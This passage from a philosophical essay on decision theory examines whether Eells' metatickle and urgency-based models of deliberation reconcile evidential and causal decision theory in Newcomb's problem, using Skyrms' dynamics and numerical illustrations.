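The usual payoffs put the mixed equilibrium so close to one-boxing that "undecided" may seem a strange word for it. If the transparent box holds $500,000 instead, and the formula for the gap stays the same, the advantage of one-boxing becomes 1,000,000d − 500,000. This is zero when d is 0.5, so the ties move to x ≈ 0.19 and x ≈ 0.81. An agent who starts at x = 0.5 settles on a 19 per cent probability that she will take both boxes. If she starts above 0.81, she ends up certain that she will take both.

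As the amount in the transparent box increases, the ties move closer together, and they meet at x = 0.5 when the box holds $800,000. If the box holds more than that, the gap is never large enough to favour one-boxing, so deliberation leads to taking both boxes from any starting point above zero. But an evidential reasoner with a gap of 0.8 would then have taken both boxes without deliberating.

Jeffrey's prisoners also end up undecided. Here x is a prisoner's probability of confessing, the formula for the gap is unchanged, and her probability that the other prisoner stays silent equals her probability that she will stay silent herself. With the prison terms given earlier, silence and confession are worth the same to her at x ≈ 0.13 and x ≈ 0.74. A prisoner who starts at x = 0.5 settles at x ≈ 0.13, where each act is worth about −1.73 to her. Jeffrey expected her to confess once she knew her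 own choice, but here she will probably stay silent.

### Why indecision blocks agreement

At a mixed equilibrium the two acts have the same conditional expected utility, so an evidential theorist has no reason to rule out either. Huttegger concludes that both are arguably permissible for the undecided agent. But taking one box is impermissible for her under causal decision theory.

Deliberation has brought the two theories somewhat closer, since she may now think that taking both boxes is no worse than taking one, whereas on the simple evidential calculation it was a mistake. But Eells had claimed that evidential theory gives the same prescriptions as causal theory, and here evidential theory permits either option while causal theory requires her to take both boxes.

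Her likely behaviour is even less reassuring. In Skyrms' models she has only the two acts to choose from and cannot randomise between them. Harper suggests reading the probabilities at which she comes to rest as the best estimate of what she would do if she had to choose in that state. On this reading, the agent with the usual payoffs would take one box 9,997 times in 10,000, so she would behave almost exactly like an evidential reasoner who didn't consider metatickles.

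Self-knowledge has not screened off her act from the contents of the box either. When deliberation comes to rest, her probability for the million is still higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by exactly the amount that makes the acts tie. That difference is 0.001 with the usual payoffs and 0.5 with $500,000 in the transparent box. In the second case, if her probability for the million again matches her probability of one-boxing, she still thinks the million is 90 per cent likely if she takes one box and 40 per cent likely if she takes both. Her act would be nearly uninformative if she were nearly certain of it, but deliberation stops before she reaches that certainty.

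Eells can't reply that the deliberator hasn't finished deliberating, because by his own description, as Sobel reports it, she recalculates only until her utilities, beliefs and inclinations reach a steady state. A mixed equilibrium is such a state. If she recalculates, she gets the same answer, and the law of motion leaves x unchanged.

An agent who starts with a probability above 0.9997 of taking both boxes does take both, as the causal theorist recommends. But she was almost certain to take both before she began deliberating, and the defence was supposed to show how someone initially drawn to one box would come to take both.

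### The causal deliberator

Skyrms compared this agent with one who follows the same law of motion but evaluates her acts by U, the causal expected utility. U(A2) is always 1,000 higher than U(A1), so x rises from any starting point above zero until she is certain that she will take both boxes.

As a causal deliberator leans towards taking both boxes, her probability for the million falls, just as an evidential deliberator's would. This lowers the expected utility of both acts by the same amount, so her ranking of them stays the same, however much she learns about the box. Huttegger notes that Newcomb's problem therefore largely hides the effect of deliberation on a causal reasoner.

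The Darwin dynamic represents her rather badly. It depends on the ratio between utilities, and her options are initially worth 500,000 and 501,000, so the first round moves x only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. Yet nothing she could discover would change her ranking, so one would expect a sensible person to take both boxes immediately. Harper makes a similar criticism of the rule in a game where a player learns nothing more about his opponent from later rounds of thinking, and concludes that the rule needs a way to cut such deliberation short.

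A deliberator who knows herself well enough has nothing to deliberate about. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows that she will maximise causal expected utility after any further information, and knows which act each piece of information would lead her to choose, then she is already sure that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so x, her probability of taking both, is 1 from the start. P(M | A1) is then undefined, and the evidential formula can't recommend one box. Eells wanted evidential and causal theory to agree, but this result follows from the agent's knowledge that she reasons causally, so it can't explain how an evidential reasoner would arrive at two boxes.

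### Would a different model of deliberation help?

Changing the speed of deliberation will not remove the mixed equilibrium. Harper reports Skyrms' result that, as long as the feedback is continuous, all rules that seek the good have the same resting points. Huttegger adds that Skyrms found similar problems in other models of evidential deliberation.

In 1990 Skyrms proved a more general result about models in which the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously over time and deliberation ends with one act having probability 1. He also required deliberation to be coherent, so that nobody could sell the agent a set of bets that she thinks fair or favourable but that are bound to lose her money overall. He showed that no such model makes the evidential and causal values of the acts converge at the end of deliberation for every coherent set of starting beliefs.

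His proof uses a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward that she gets only if the prediction is right, worth 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. She is certain that the demon is right, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that she will choose act 1. A bettor can therefore buy from her, for nothing, a bet that pays a dollar if the demon is wrong. If her probability of an error rose above zero, the bettor could sell the bet back to her at a profit. Coherence therefore keeps that probability at zero, and the evidential values of the acts stay at 1 and 2 however long she thinks. If she settles on act 1, however, the causal values are 1 and 0, so evidential and causal theory rank the acts in opposite ways. If she settles on act 2, both theories rank it first, but the values still differ because the causal ones are 0 and 2.

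Seidenfeld's infallible predictor case works in the same way. Skyrms conceded that the theorem may not be decisive, because a defender could say that the right kind of rational agent would never have such starting beliefs. He also accepted that in certain special cases a plausible model makes the theories agree in the limit. The 1982 argument is harder to answer in this way, because in it the gap closes exactly as Eells and Jeffrey wanted and the deliberator still ends up undecided.

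The deliberator's indecision depends on both the law of motion and the assumption about the gap, so a defender could give up either. Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, kept the assumption but replaced the law with a model in which an agent who feels the urgency of deciding avoids indecision as time runs short. Huttegger later replaced the assumption instead.

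## How does Eells' model use urgency, and does haste lead to two boxes?

After Eells dropped Skyrms' law of motion, he needed another account of how an agent's inclinations change as she deliberates. He proposed continual conditional expected utility maximisation, combined with the urgency of deciding. Eells (1989), in *The popcorn problem*, still defended the approach, by then as a theory of "deliberation-probability dynamics". He was responding to an alleged counterexample from Sobel in which neither act is dominant.

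### Calculating again and again

Sobel sets out the procedure that Eells expected a fully rational agent to follow when she applies evidential theory:

1. She calculates the conditional expected utility of each act from her present probabilities.
2. She inclines, tentatively, towards one decision.
3. She takes this inclination into account and calculates again.
4. She adjusts her inclination to the new results and goes back to step 3.
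5. She stops when another round would leave everything as it is: the expected utilities, her probabilities for acts and states, and her inclination.

If she starts out evenly torn and the predictor is right nine times in ten, her first calculation puts one-boxing ahead by 799,000, so she leans towards it. Her second calculation therefore uses a smaller gap and a lower x, her probability of taking both boxes.

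The loop helps with a difficulty in the original metatickle argument, where an agent who discovered that her attitudes favoured one box thereby acquired attitudes that favoured both. In the 1984 model, one would expect this shift between one round and the next. Her self-knowledge also comes from the loop, and Armendt notes that she may gain it by observing her own deliberation.

Eells held that this process would eventually make the states probabilistically independent of any act that, in the agent's view, has no influence on them. Taking both boxes would then maximise conditional expected utility in Newcomb's problem, because it is the dominant act. Sobel calls it a good question whether Eells was right about the independence, but grants it for the sake of argument.

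The five steps do not guarantee independence by themselves. Skyrms' deliberator can follow all of them and still come to rest at x ≈ 0.0003, with a gap of 0.001. The process can end in independence only if something keeps her from resting there, and in Eells' model that is urgency.

### What urgency adds

On Huttegger's account, how averse an agent is to indecision depends on how quickly she wants to decide, and the aversion appears late in deliberation. This timing makes sense because indecision is useful early on, when she learns about herself by noticing which way she leans. Later she has less to learn and less time to learn it.

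This aversion conflicts with the last clause of Skyrms' law, which keeps x constant when the two acts tie. An agent who can't bear to stay undecided will leave the tie even though neither act looks better to her. Expected utility doesn't favour either direction, so the aversion must also determine which act she moves towards, and Eells' conclusion depends on which act that is.

According to Khan, Eells also lets the agent's probabilities change discontinuously, whereas Skyrms and Huttegger both assume that x changes continuously. An agent whose x falls smoothly cannot get past the tie without stopping at it, but if x can jump from one side of the tie to the other, she need never be at it.

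An agent needs a step long enough to carry her past the point where she would otherwise settle, and deliberating in separate rounds doesn't guarantee one. The Darwin dynamic also proceeds in rounds, but an agent who follows it from x = 0.5 still ends up at 0.0003, because her steps shrink as she approaches that value.

Skyrms' own framework allows long steps. In one game Harper discusses, a player starts out evenly torn between carrying out a threat, which is worth 0 to her, and backing down, which is worth 0.5. Her status quo is worth 0.25, so the Darwin dynamic doubles the probability of backing down from 0.5 to 1 in a single round. Under the same rule, her opponent moves slowly towards his best act, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and so on, and reaches only 0.995 after eight rounds. The rule works with ratios of utilities, so it produces a jump to certainty only when the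 alternative is worth nothing. Taking both boxes is always worth at least 1,000, so the evidential deliberator never makes such a jump in Newcomb's problem. Eells' agent would instead have to jump because she wants the matter settled.

### Why Eells expected two boxes

Eells thought it natural that x would be very close to 0 or very close to 1 at the moment of choice. Together with the closing gap, this idea yields an argument for two-boxing that doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A reconstruction of it needs three premises about the moment of choice:

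1. x is nearer to 0 or to 1 than the points at which the acts tie.
2. The agent's conditional expected utilities are up to date, so they reflect this value of x.
3. She will perform whichever act has the higher conditional expected utility, and she knows this about herself.

Given the first two premises, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, since the gap is below 0.001 whether she is almost sure of taking one box or almost sure of taking both. Given the third premise, she takes both boxes and knows that she will. So x cannot be near 0 and must be near 1. Somebody who is almost sure she will take one box has not reached the moment of choice, because her own calculation gives her a reason to change her mind.

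This is a good argument. It doesn't rely on the law of motion, and it explains why the two ends differ even though taking both boxes looks better at each. Near-certainty of taking one box gives the agent reason to change her mind, but near-certainty of taking both does not. The same asymmetry appears under Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, which an act passes if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Eells' agent doesn't need the test as a separate rule, because she finds out that one-boxing fails it by nearly deciding on one box and calculating again.

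Harper proposed a different rule in 1985. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, a 1986 paper by Paul Weirich, interprets it as telling the agent to discard the options that are not ratifiable and, from those remaining, to take the one with the highest expected utility at the last moment for deliberation. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so her probabilities when time runs out hardly matter. Eells' agent, by contrast, goes by conditional expected utility alone, so her choice depends on the value of x at the last moment.

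Skyrms' deliberator avoids the conclusion because the first premise is false of her. She is at a tie, so neither act has the higher expected utility and the third premise doesn't determine what she should do. But with the usual payoffs her tie is at 0.0003, which would ordinarily count as very close to 0, so Eells' remark about the moment of choice, taken at face value, doesn't exclude her. For the argument to work, x must be closer to certainty than the tie is, wherever the tie is.

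Urgency might supply what is missing. Suppose the agent has deliberated at leisure, as Skyrms described, and settled at x = 0.0003. Time is now short, and she can no longer tolerate her remaining doubt. If she removes most of it and x falls to 0.0001, two-boxing is ahead by 680. Skyrms' law would then move her back to 0.0003, returning her to the indecision she wants to escape. She can be nearly certain of an act and also find it the better one only when x is above 0.9997. If she can get there in one step, she will end her deliberation by taking both boxes.

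Huttegger objects that deliberation need not end in near-certainty and might just as well end in indecision. This seems right for an agent who feels no urgency, and it shows how much Eells' conclusion depends on urgency.

### A numerical test of haste

It is harder to say what happens to an agent who is still evenly torn when the pressure to decide sets in. The earlier formula for the closing gap, d = 3.2x(1 − x), can be used to test this case. The agents in the test are illustrations, not Eells' own.

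One way to hurry is to stop deliberating early. An agent who starts at x = 0.5 and acts on her first calculation takes one box, because one-boxing is ahead by 799,000. If she has time for four rounds of the Darwin dynamic, one-boxing is still ahead by about 142,000. Further rounds shrink the lead but never reverse it, so she takes one box no matter when she stops.

A deadline is therefore worse for an evidential reasoner than for a causal one. Huttegger mentions later work by Armendt on causal deliberation, which allows a rational decision maker to stop early if costs or other constraints force her to. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner will take both boxes no matter when she stops, because her ranking never changes.

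Another way to hurry is to make up one's mind quickly and then check. Suppose that after each calculation the agent becomes nearly certain that she will perform the act that currently looks better, and keeps only a small doubt, q, that she will perform the other one. If one-boxing is ahead, x jumps to q, and if two-boxing is ahead, x jumps to 1 − q. She then calculates again. Her first calculation, at x = 0.5, always favours one box by 799,000, so she always jumps to q first. What happens next depends on the size of q:

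| Doubt she keeps, q | Better act at x = q | Next move | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one box, by 30,680 | stays at 0.01 | one box |
| 0.001 | one box, by about 2,200 | stays at 0.001 | one box |
| 0.0001 | two boxes, by 680 | jumps to 0.9999 | two boxes |

The agent in the last row calculates a third time at x = 0.9999. Two-boxing is ahead by 680 there as well, so she sticks with it. After one change of mind, she has reached the steady state that Sobel describes, in which another round of calculation would change nothing, and Eells' conclusion is true of her.

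It is not true of the other two. They are 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent sure of what they will do, which is surer than most people are about most of their decisions, and they take one box. Starting out nearly sure that they will take both boxes doesn't change this. An agent with q = 0.01 who starts out 99 per cent sure that she will take both boxes finds one-boxing ahead by 30,680, jumps to x = 0.01, and stays there.

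The agent who ends up with both boxes always becomes surer of whichever act she currently ranks higher, as Skyrms' deliberator does. In this illustration, whether she takes both boxes depends on the length of her steps.

Such long steps are unjustified if she understands the problem. When she jumps to 0.0001, she becomes 99.99 per cent sure that her deliberation will end with one box, because one-boxing is far ahead and she chooses by expected utility. But she can work out in advance that being nearly certain of one-boxing would put two-boxing ahead. The lead of 799,000 is therefore poor evidence of how her deliberation will end.

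A defender could reply that an agent with this much foresight should skip the detour and immediately become nearly certain that she will take both boxes. That is correct if she knows that she will calculate again after her first jump. But if she knows that she will have to act on her first calculation, she would be right to predict that she will take one box. Her prediction depends on how many more rounds of calculation she expects, and so on how urgent she thinks the decision is.

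### How close to certain is close enough?

The payoffs determine how small the agent's doubt, q, must be before two-boxing comes out ahead. The following table uses the same formula for the gap to show this threshold for different sums in the transparent box. The last column shows what happens to an agent who starts at x = 0.5 and keeps a doubt of 0.01.

| Sum in the transparent box | Two boxes ahead if q is below | Agent with q = 0.01 |
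|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.0003 | one box |
| $10,000 | 0.003 | one box |
| $100,000 | 0.03 | two boxes |
| $500,000 | 0.19 | two boxes |

With $100,000 in the transparent box, she still jumps to x = 0.01 first, because one-boxing is initially ahead by 700,000. But at 0.01 two-boxing is ahead by about 68,000, so she jumps to 0.99 and stays. She needs only the confidence of an ordinary firm decision to end up two-boxing.

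So Eells' mechanism works best where the sure gain is a substantial part of what is at stake, as it is in many of the medical cases that made people care about the dispute. For the smoker who values smoking at 1 and avoiding cancer at 10, the acts tie at a gap of 0.1, the same ratio as in the row for $100,000. If her gap closed according to the same formula, a doubt of 3 per cent would be small enough for the mechanism to work. In the original problem, where the sure gain is $1,000 and the possible prize is $1,000,000, the mechanism needs a certainty that few people have about anything they are going to do.

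The speed at which the gap closes matters too. Eells assumes that it goes to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, which leaves the shape of the curve open. Suppose d = 1.6√(x(1 − x)). The gap is again 0.8 when the agent is evenly torn and zero when she is certain, but it closes more slowly near the ends. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is now ahead by about 15,000 at x = 0.0001. The agent whose haste led her to two boxes in the earlier test therefore takes one box here, and the ranking would change only if her doubt fell below about four in ten million.

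If the gap closes faster, the agent doesn't need to be as certain of her act. With d = 12.8x²(1 − x)², which also peaks at 0.8, a doubt of a little under 0.009 is enough. It is unclear which curve would suit a real deliberator. The metatickle argument gives a reason to think that an agent who knows her own mind learns little from her act, but no reason to think that the gap is below 0.001 by the time she is 99 or 99.9 per cent sure.

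The illustration assumed that the agent ends up equally confident after each calculation, whatever the margin. A lead of 799,000 may well make her 99.99 per cent sure that she will take one box, but a lead of 680, in a problem about a million dollars, might make her only, say, 99 per cent sure that she will take both. At x = 0.99, one-boxing is ahead by 30,680, so she jumps back to 0.0001, finds two-boxing ahead by 680, and returns to 0.99. She repeats this cycle for as long as she has time.

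Such an agent never reaches a steady state, and what she does when time runs out depends on which calculation she made last. If she made it at 0.0001 she takes both boxes, and if she made it at 0.99 she takes one. In each case she does the opposite of what she had expected, so the third premise of the argument for two boxes is false of her, or at least she doesn't know that it is true. For Eells' conclusion to hold, urgency would also have to make a small advantage produce as firm a decision as a large one. That isn't absurd, since people do sometimes settle on an act because it is slightly better.

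### Does wanting to be finished favour one box?

Huttegger's main objection to the model is that attitudes to speed lie outside evidential decision theory. He also remarks in a note, without elaborating, that it is unclear whether urgency to act "on its own" leads to two-boxing rather than one-boxing. The test supports this doubt, since the same wish to decide quickly leads an agent who stops early or jumps to 99 per cent certainty to one-box, but leads an agent who jumps to 99.99 per cent and calculates again to two-box.

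The trouble arises partly because "indecision" can mean two things. It can mean uncertainty about what one will do, which is greatest at x = 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, or it can mean that neither act looks better than the other, which happens only at a tie. With $500,000 in the transparent box, an agent at the lower tie is undecided in both senses, because she thinks it 19 per cent likely that she will take both boxes. With the usual payoffs, an agent at the tie at x = 0.0003 is undecided in the second sense but hardly in the first, because she is 99.97 per cent sure that she will take one box.

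An aversion to uncertainty would hardly trouble her. It would be strongest in the middle of the range, where she has the most doubt, and from x = 0.5 it would push her towards one box, which ranks higher there. Near the tie at 0.0003, where Eells needs the aversion, she would have almost no doubt left for it to act on. An aversion to ties would make her leave 0.0003, but she could satisfy it by picking an act, and on Harper's reading of her act probabilities she would nearly always pick one box.

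Even an agent who gets past the tie may not take both boxes. Suppose she has reached x = 0.0001 and sees that two-boxing is ahead by $680. To act on this, she has to give up a plan of which she was 99.99 per cent sure and reopen a question she wanted to close. If being finished is worth more to her than $680, she will keep to the plan. The most she could gain by reopening the question is $1,000, which is two-boxing's lead when x reaches 0. With the usual payoffs, then, a strong enough wish to be finished favours one-boxing. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the wish would have to be far stronger, since an agent at x = 0.1 already sees two-boxing ahead by $212,000.

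One reading of urgency answers Huttegger's doubt. It takes urgency to be a refusal to treat the matter as settled until the agent is nearly certain of an act and a fresh calculation, made in that state, still ranks the act first. Urgency in this sense is not a deadline or impatience with further thought. The near-certainty must go beyond the point at which the acts tie. The agent must also be able to move from one end of the range to the other without getting stuck in between, and be as firm about a narrow preference as about a wide one. Such an agent can settle on two boxes but not on one, because a fresh calculation made when she is nearly certain of taking one box will always rank taking two higher.

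This reading is compatible with how Huttegger and Khan describe the model, since both write of avoiding states of indecision and not of cutting deliberation short. It also fits the repeated calculation that Sobel describes. But it requires more deliberation than a hurried person would ordinarily want. In the example with q = 0.0001, one-boxing leads by 799,000 in the agent's first calculation, and she takes both boxes only because she doesn't act on that result. She has to decide to take one box and then, with time running out, work through the problem again.

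## Is the speed of a decision a matter of preference?

Huttegger denies that Eells has reconciled evidential decision theory with causal decision theory, even if urgency leads an agent to take both boxes. Evidential theory uses an agent's probabilities and her preferences, which her utilities represent. Two people can share both but differ in temperament, so that one rushes into a choice and the other puts it off. Eells' model makes the choice depend on this difference. Huttegger concludes that Eells has developed a new, deliberative decision theory, which includes parts of evidential theory but is distinct from it. Khan agrees and calls the model a large deviation from traditional evidential theory. Both say only that the model "arguably" fails.

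The objection claims that an agent's attitude to speed is not part of her preferences, and that a reconciliation should change evidential theory as little as possible, because the metatickle argument was supposed to show that the theory, properly applied, already favours taking two boxes. The objection needs both claims, because Eells would have added nothing to the theory if urgency were an ordinary preference, and the novelty of urgency would hardly matter if a larger revision were acceptable.

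Huttegger writes that in Eells' model the agent's deliberative thinking expresses part of her "preferential attitudes". This suggests that wanting to decide soon is a preference, and that Eells only put it in the wrong place. The obvious reply for a defender of Eells is to move it into the utilities.

### Charging for delay

Jeffrey's version of evidential theory can represent a preference for deciding quickly. As Khan explains, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in Jeffrey's framework, and an agent can attach a probability and a desirability to any of them. "I decide within the hour" is a proposition too, so an impatient agent can prefer it to be true. It is a further question whether such a preference does what Eells needs.

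Suppose that by the time the agent acts, the delay has cost her the equivalent of c dollars, whichever act she performs. Each of the four outcomes is then worth c less to her, and the conditional expected utility of an act becomes

[u(A and M) − c] × P(M | A) + [u(A and not M) − c] × P(not M | A).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is just V(A) − c. The difference between the acts is therefore

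[V(A1) − c] − [V(A2) − c] = V(A1) − V(A2) = 1,000,000d − 1,000.

The cost cancels out, so the acts still tie when the evidential gap, d, is 0.001. With the earlier formula d = 3.2x(1 − x), the ties stay at x ≈ 0.0003 and x ≈ 0.9997. Skyrms' law of motion depends only on which act has the higher expected utility, so x moves in the same direction as before at every point.

It makes no difference if c grows over time, or if it is a discomfort that the agent feels most when she is evenly torn, because at any given moment c is the same whichever act she performs. It also doesn't help to suppose that delay shrinks the payoffs. If every payoff falls by a tenth, the difference in expected utility between the acts also falls by a tenth, and it is still zero at the same values of x.

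Under some rules, a fixed cost can change how fast she decides. The Darwin dynamic uses ratios of utilities, so subtracting 100,000 from every outcome increases the better act's relative advantage. In the first round, x then falls from 0.5 to about 0.001 instead of 0.10, but she still ends up at 0.0003.

The ties would move only if delay were worse for the agent with one act than with the other. This is true of an agent who hates reopening a question, but if she is already leaning towards one box, her dislike counts against taking both. For an evenly torn agent to prefer two boxes, the time lost by taking one would have to be worth $799,000 more to her than the time lost by taking both, and nothing in Newcomb's problem makes one-boxing slower.

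### Waiting as a third option

The disadvantages of delay can still favour acting over waiting. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, sketches an account in which an agent repeatedly compares doing one act, doing another, and seeking more information before she decides. She should continue deliberating only while the expected utility of doing so, including its outcome, is at least as high as that of acting now. Armendt has causal deliberators in mind and doesn't develop a full theory. The following example illustrates how the idea might apply to an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem.

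Let W be the option of deliberating for another round, at a cost of c, and then acting. At the mixed equilibrium near x = 0.0003, each act is worth about 999,700 if the agent's probability for the million equals her probability of taking one box. Another round would leave her exactly where she is, so

V(W) = V(A1) − c = V(A2) − c.

Either act is better than waiting, however small the loss from delay. The agent should therefore stop deliberating and act, so a mixed equilibrium need not leave her undecided. But her utilities don't determine which act she should perform, so one-boxing is still permissible.

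Armendt makes a similar point about another problem, in which an agent keeps changing her mind. He says that people may well feel uneasy about the instability, but that it is hard to see how an aversion to it could favour one particular option. He advises someone who recognises that she is heading for a tie to go ahead and pick.

At the start of deliberation, a price on delay makes things worse for Eells. Suppose the agent is evenly torn and believes that the predictor foresaw her final choice, however long she takes to reach it. A later act is then the same evidence about the box as an immediate one. Her present probabilities give these values:

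| What she does | Conditional expected utility at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| takes one box now | 900,000 |
| takes both boxes now | 101,000 |
| deliberates further, then takes one box | 900,000 − c |
| deliberates further, then takes both boxes | 101,000 − c |

The best option is to take one box immediately. If she believed Eells and expected further deliberation to end with two boxes, she would rather not deliberate even if it were free, and would pay up to $799,000 to stop. Good's theorem says that it is best to learn before choosing if learning is free. It fails for her because what she learned would lead her to an act that she now regards as very bad news about what is in the box.

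A causal reasoner who has to pay for delay will also act immediately, but she will take both boxes.

A penalty for delay helps Eells if his agent has already jumped past the tie. At x = 0.0001, taking both boxes is ahead by 680, and the penalty gives her a reason to act before she drifts back to 0.0003. But it would equally have given her a reason to take one box at any earlier stage, because it makes her act on whatever ranking she has when it starts to apply.

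### The speed constant in Skyrms' rules

A defender might reply that Skyrms' own models of deliberation contain something very like haste. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, describes a family of rules that Skyrms took from game theory, known as the Nash dynamics. The covetability of an act is the amount by which its utility exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't exceed it:

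cov(A) = max(V(A) − V(status quo), 0).

In each round, the agent revises her probability for the act as follows:

new P(A) = [k × P(A) + cov(A)] / [k + the sum of all covetabilities].

Skyrms called k the "index of caution". The higher it is, the more slowly the deliberator moves towards acts that look better than the status quo. In Pacuit's example, k is 10, and the probability of an act with a covetability of 0.16 rises from 0.2 to only about 0.213 in one round. With k at 1, it would rise to 0.31.

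Nothing in the agent's utilities determines k, so Skyrms seems to have used a non-preferential attitude to speed before Eells did. However, k has no effect on where the resting points lie. When the two acts tie, neither is better than the status quo, both covetabilities are zero, and the rule leaves x unchanged whatever k is. Khan gives the version for continuous time:

dP(A)/dt = [cov(A) − P(A) × the sum of all covetabilities] / [k + the sum of all covetabilities].

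Here k occurs only in the denominator, so it affects how fast x changes but not the direction of change or where x comes to rest. A cautious agent and a hasty one who both start at 0.5 pass through the same values of x on their way to 0.0003, but the hasty one gets near it sooner.

In separate rounds, a hasty agent can jump over a resting point. The following illustration applies the rule to Newcomb's problem, with utilities in dollars, x starting at 0.5 and the same formula for the gap:

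| k | x after round 1 | after round 2 | after round 3 | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999 | 0.99994 | 1 |

When k is 1, the agent jumps from near-certainty that she will take one box to near-certainty that she will take both, but she lands just short of the tie at 0.9997 and falls back. When k is 0.1, she lands beyond the tie and goes on to take both boxes. So an agent can reach Eells' conclusion by a rule of the kind Skyrms recommended, if she deliberates in separate rounds and k is below about 0.3. This is better for Eells than the continuous-time result suggests.

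It also shows what is right in Huttegger's objection. The agents in the last two rows start with the same probabilities and utilities, but one settles at a tie where she is almost sure to take one box, and the other takes both. The difference is due entirely to k. Even if a wish for speed is sometimes a preference, and any model of deliberation has to include some speed, one can still object that the recommended act shouldn't vary with speed when everything that evidential theory takes into account is the same.

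### How small must the change be?

Huttegger's other claim, that a reconciliation should be minimal, needs some care, because every model of deliberation adds something to Jeffrey's theory. Skyrms added the law of motion, and Huttegger adds a rule by which the evidential gap shrinks over time. These additions have some basis in what the agent expects to choose and what she learns about herself. But if she leaves a tie because time is short, she has learned nothing that favours the act she moves towards.

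Sobel distinguishes defences of evidential theory, which leave it unrevised, from conservative revisions of it. He counts Jeffrey's test of ratifiability as a revision because it replaces the rule of maximising conditional expected utility. He calls it relatively conservative because it avoids causal notions and adds only one basic notion, that of a decision as distinct from the act and prior to it. He treats Eells' repeated recalculation as a defence, but his outline of the method doesn't mention urgency.

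With urgency included, Eells' model looks more like a conservative revision. It adds a basic notion, the agent's attitude to how soon she must decide, but it evaluates acts without causal notions. In one respect it is more conservative than Jeffrey's test, since the agent still performs whichever act has the highest conditional expected utility when she finishes deliberating.

Huttegger therefore seems right that Eells changed the theory, but the change need not be a serious fault. Someone who wants to recommend taking both boxes without giving an account of causation could welcome a revision that reliably did so. The revision would still be a retreat from Eells' 1982 claim that the two theories already agreed.

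### May a rational agent stop early?

Causal theorists also disagree about whether time pressure belongs in a theory of rational choice at all. Joyce holds that a fully rational choice requires full information. As Armendt explains this requirement, a deliberator must learn any free information that bears on her decision before she decides. Her own deliberation may keep producing such information until she reaches an equilibrium, and if so, she isn't in a position to choose until then.

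Frank Arntzenius, another causal theorist, goes further and holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium. He regards the step-by-step model of deliberation as only an aid to seeing that an equilibrium exists.

Eells' account fits poorly with either view. If an evidential reasoner had to meet Joyce's standard, she would deliberate until she reached the tie, where both acts are permissible. Arntzenius' ideal agent has no later stages of deliberation in which to grow impatient. But Joyce's requirement covers only free information, and Armendt points out that it does not apply when deliberation has a cost. Skyrms, too, required an equilibrium only if processing costs are neglected, and Pacuit notes that his implementations used a "satisficing level", a point at which the result is good enough.

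Armendt thinks that causal decision theory requires no equilibrium. An agent may stop deliberating because she is tired, because she has other things to do, or because something interrupts her. Whenever she stops, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility by her beliefs at that moment.

He applies this to a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. If h is her probability that she would hit, shooting is worth 20h − 10.

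At first she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, and so unlikely to have the lesion. Suppose this puts h at 0.8. Shooting is then worth 6, and she becomes inclined to shoot. But this inclination is evidence of the lesion. If it brings h down to 0.2, shooting is worth −6 and refraining is better. Leaning towards refraining then suggests that she doesn't have the lesion. Under causal theory, she should shoot if she stops after the first calculation and refrain if she stops after the second. Armendt accepts both recommendations as correct for the beliefs she has at the time.

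Probably the best answer to the complaint that Eells lets timing affect the choice is that some causal theorists do too. On Armendt's view, what a causal reasoner should do can depend on when she runs out of time or patience. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* describes a rule of Harper's that also refers to the last moment for deliberation. If causal theorists may allow this, it is unfair to forbid it to an evidential theorist.

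But time pressure has a smaller role in Armendt's account than in Eells' model. In Armendt's account, it ends Mary's deliberation, and her current beliefs and values then determine the act. Her beliefs about the lesion have changed between the two calculations, so she has a reason to act differently. An evidential reasoner who starts evenly torn in Newcomb's problem and moves gradually never rates two-boxing above one-boxing, no matter when she stops. Armendt's view would make her haste rational, but it would not require her to take both boxes.

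### The cost of thinking

Treating delay as a third option assumes that the agent can put a value on another round of thought. The statistician Leonard Savage raised a difficulty with this in 1967. The theory of personal probability requires an agent to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so if she had to bet on a remote digit of π, she would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replied that the problem is entirely general.

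An invented example shows where a paradox might arise. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and computing it costs $50. A sensible person guesses. To justify this by expected utility, she gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so a guess is worth $1 and computing the digit would add only $9. But mathematics already determines the digit, so by the theory's own standard she should give it a probability of 1, which leaves her nothing to compute. The theory can justify avoiding the expense of thinking only if it allows that someone can be rational without having drawn every consequence of what she knows. Deciding whether to compute also takes thought, which itself uses resources.

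The agent in front of the boxes has the same difficulty. To know what another round of deliberation is worth, she has to know where it would lead her. If she can already tell that it would lead her to x ≈ 0.0003, she has the information the round was supposed to provide, and if she can't, she has to guess what the round is worth. This does no harm at the mixed equilibrium, where another round would change nothing. Elsewhere, she would need a theory of rational choice for people who don't yet know the results of their own calculations.

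If Savage's worry is justified, making urgency a preference would also be a substantial modification of evidential theory, which gives Eells some reason to have left it out of the utilities. Porter's (2024) account in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency* would support him. On this account, urgent considerations pre-empt deliberation about less urgent ones, and urgency sets standards for how people handle considerations rather than being another consideration to weigh.

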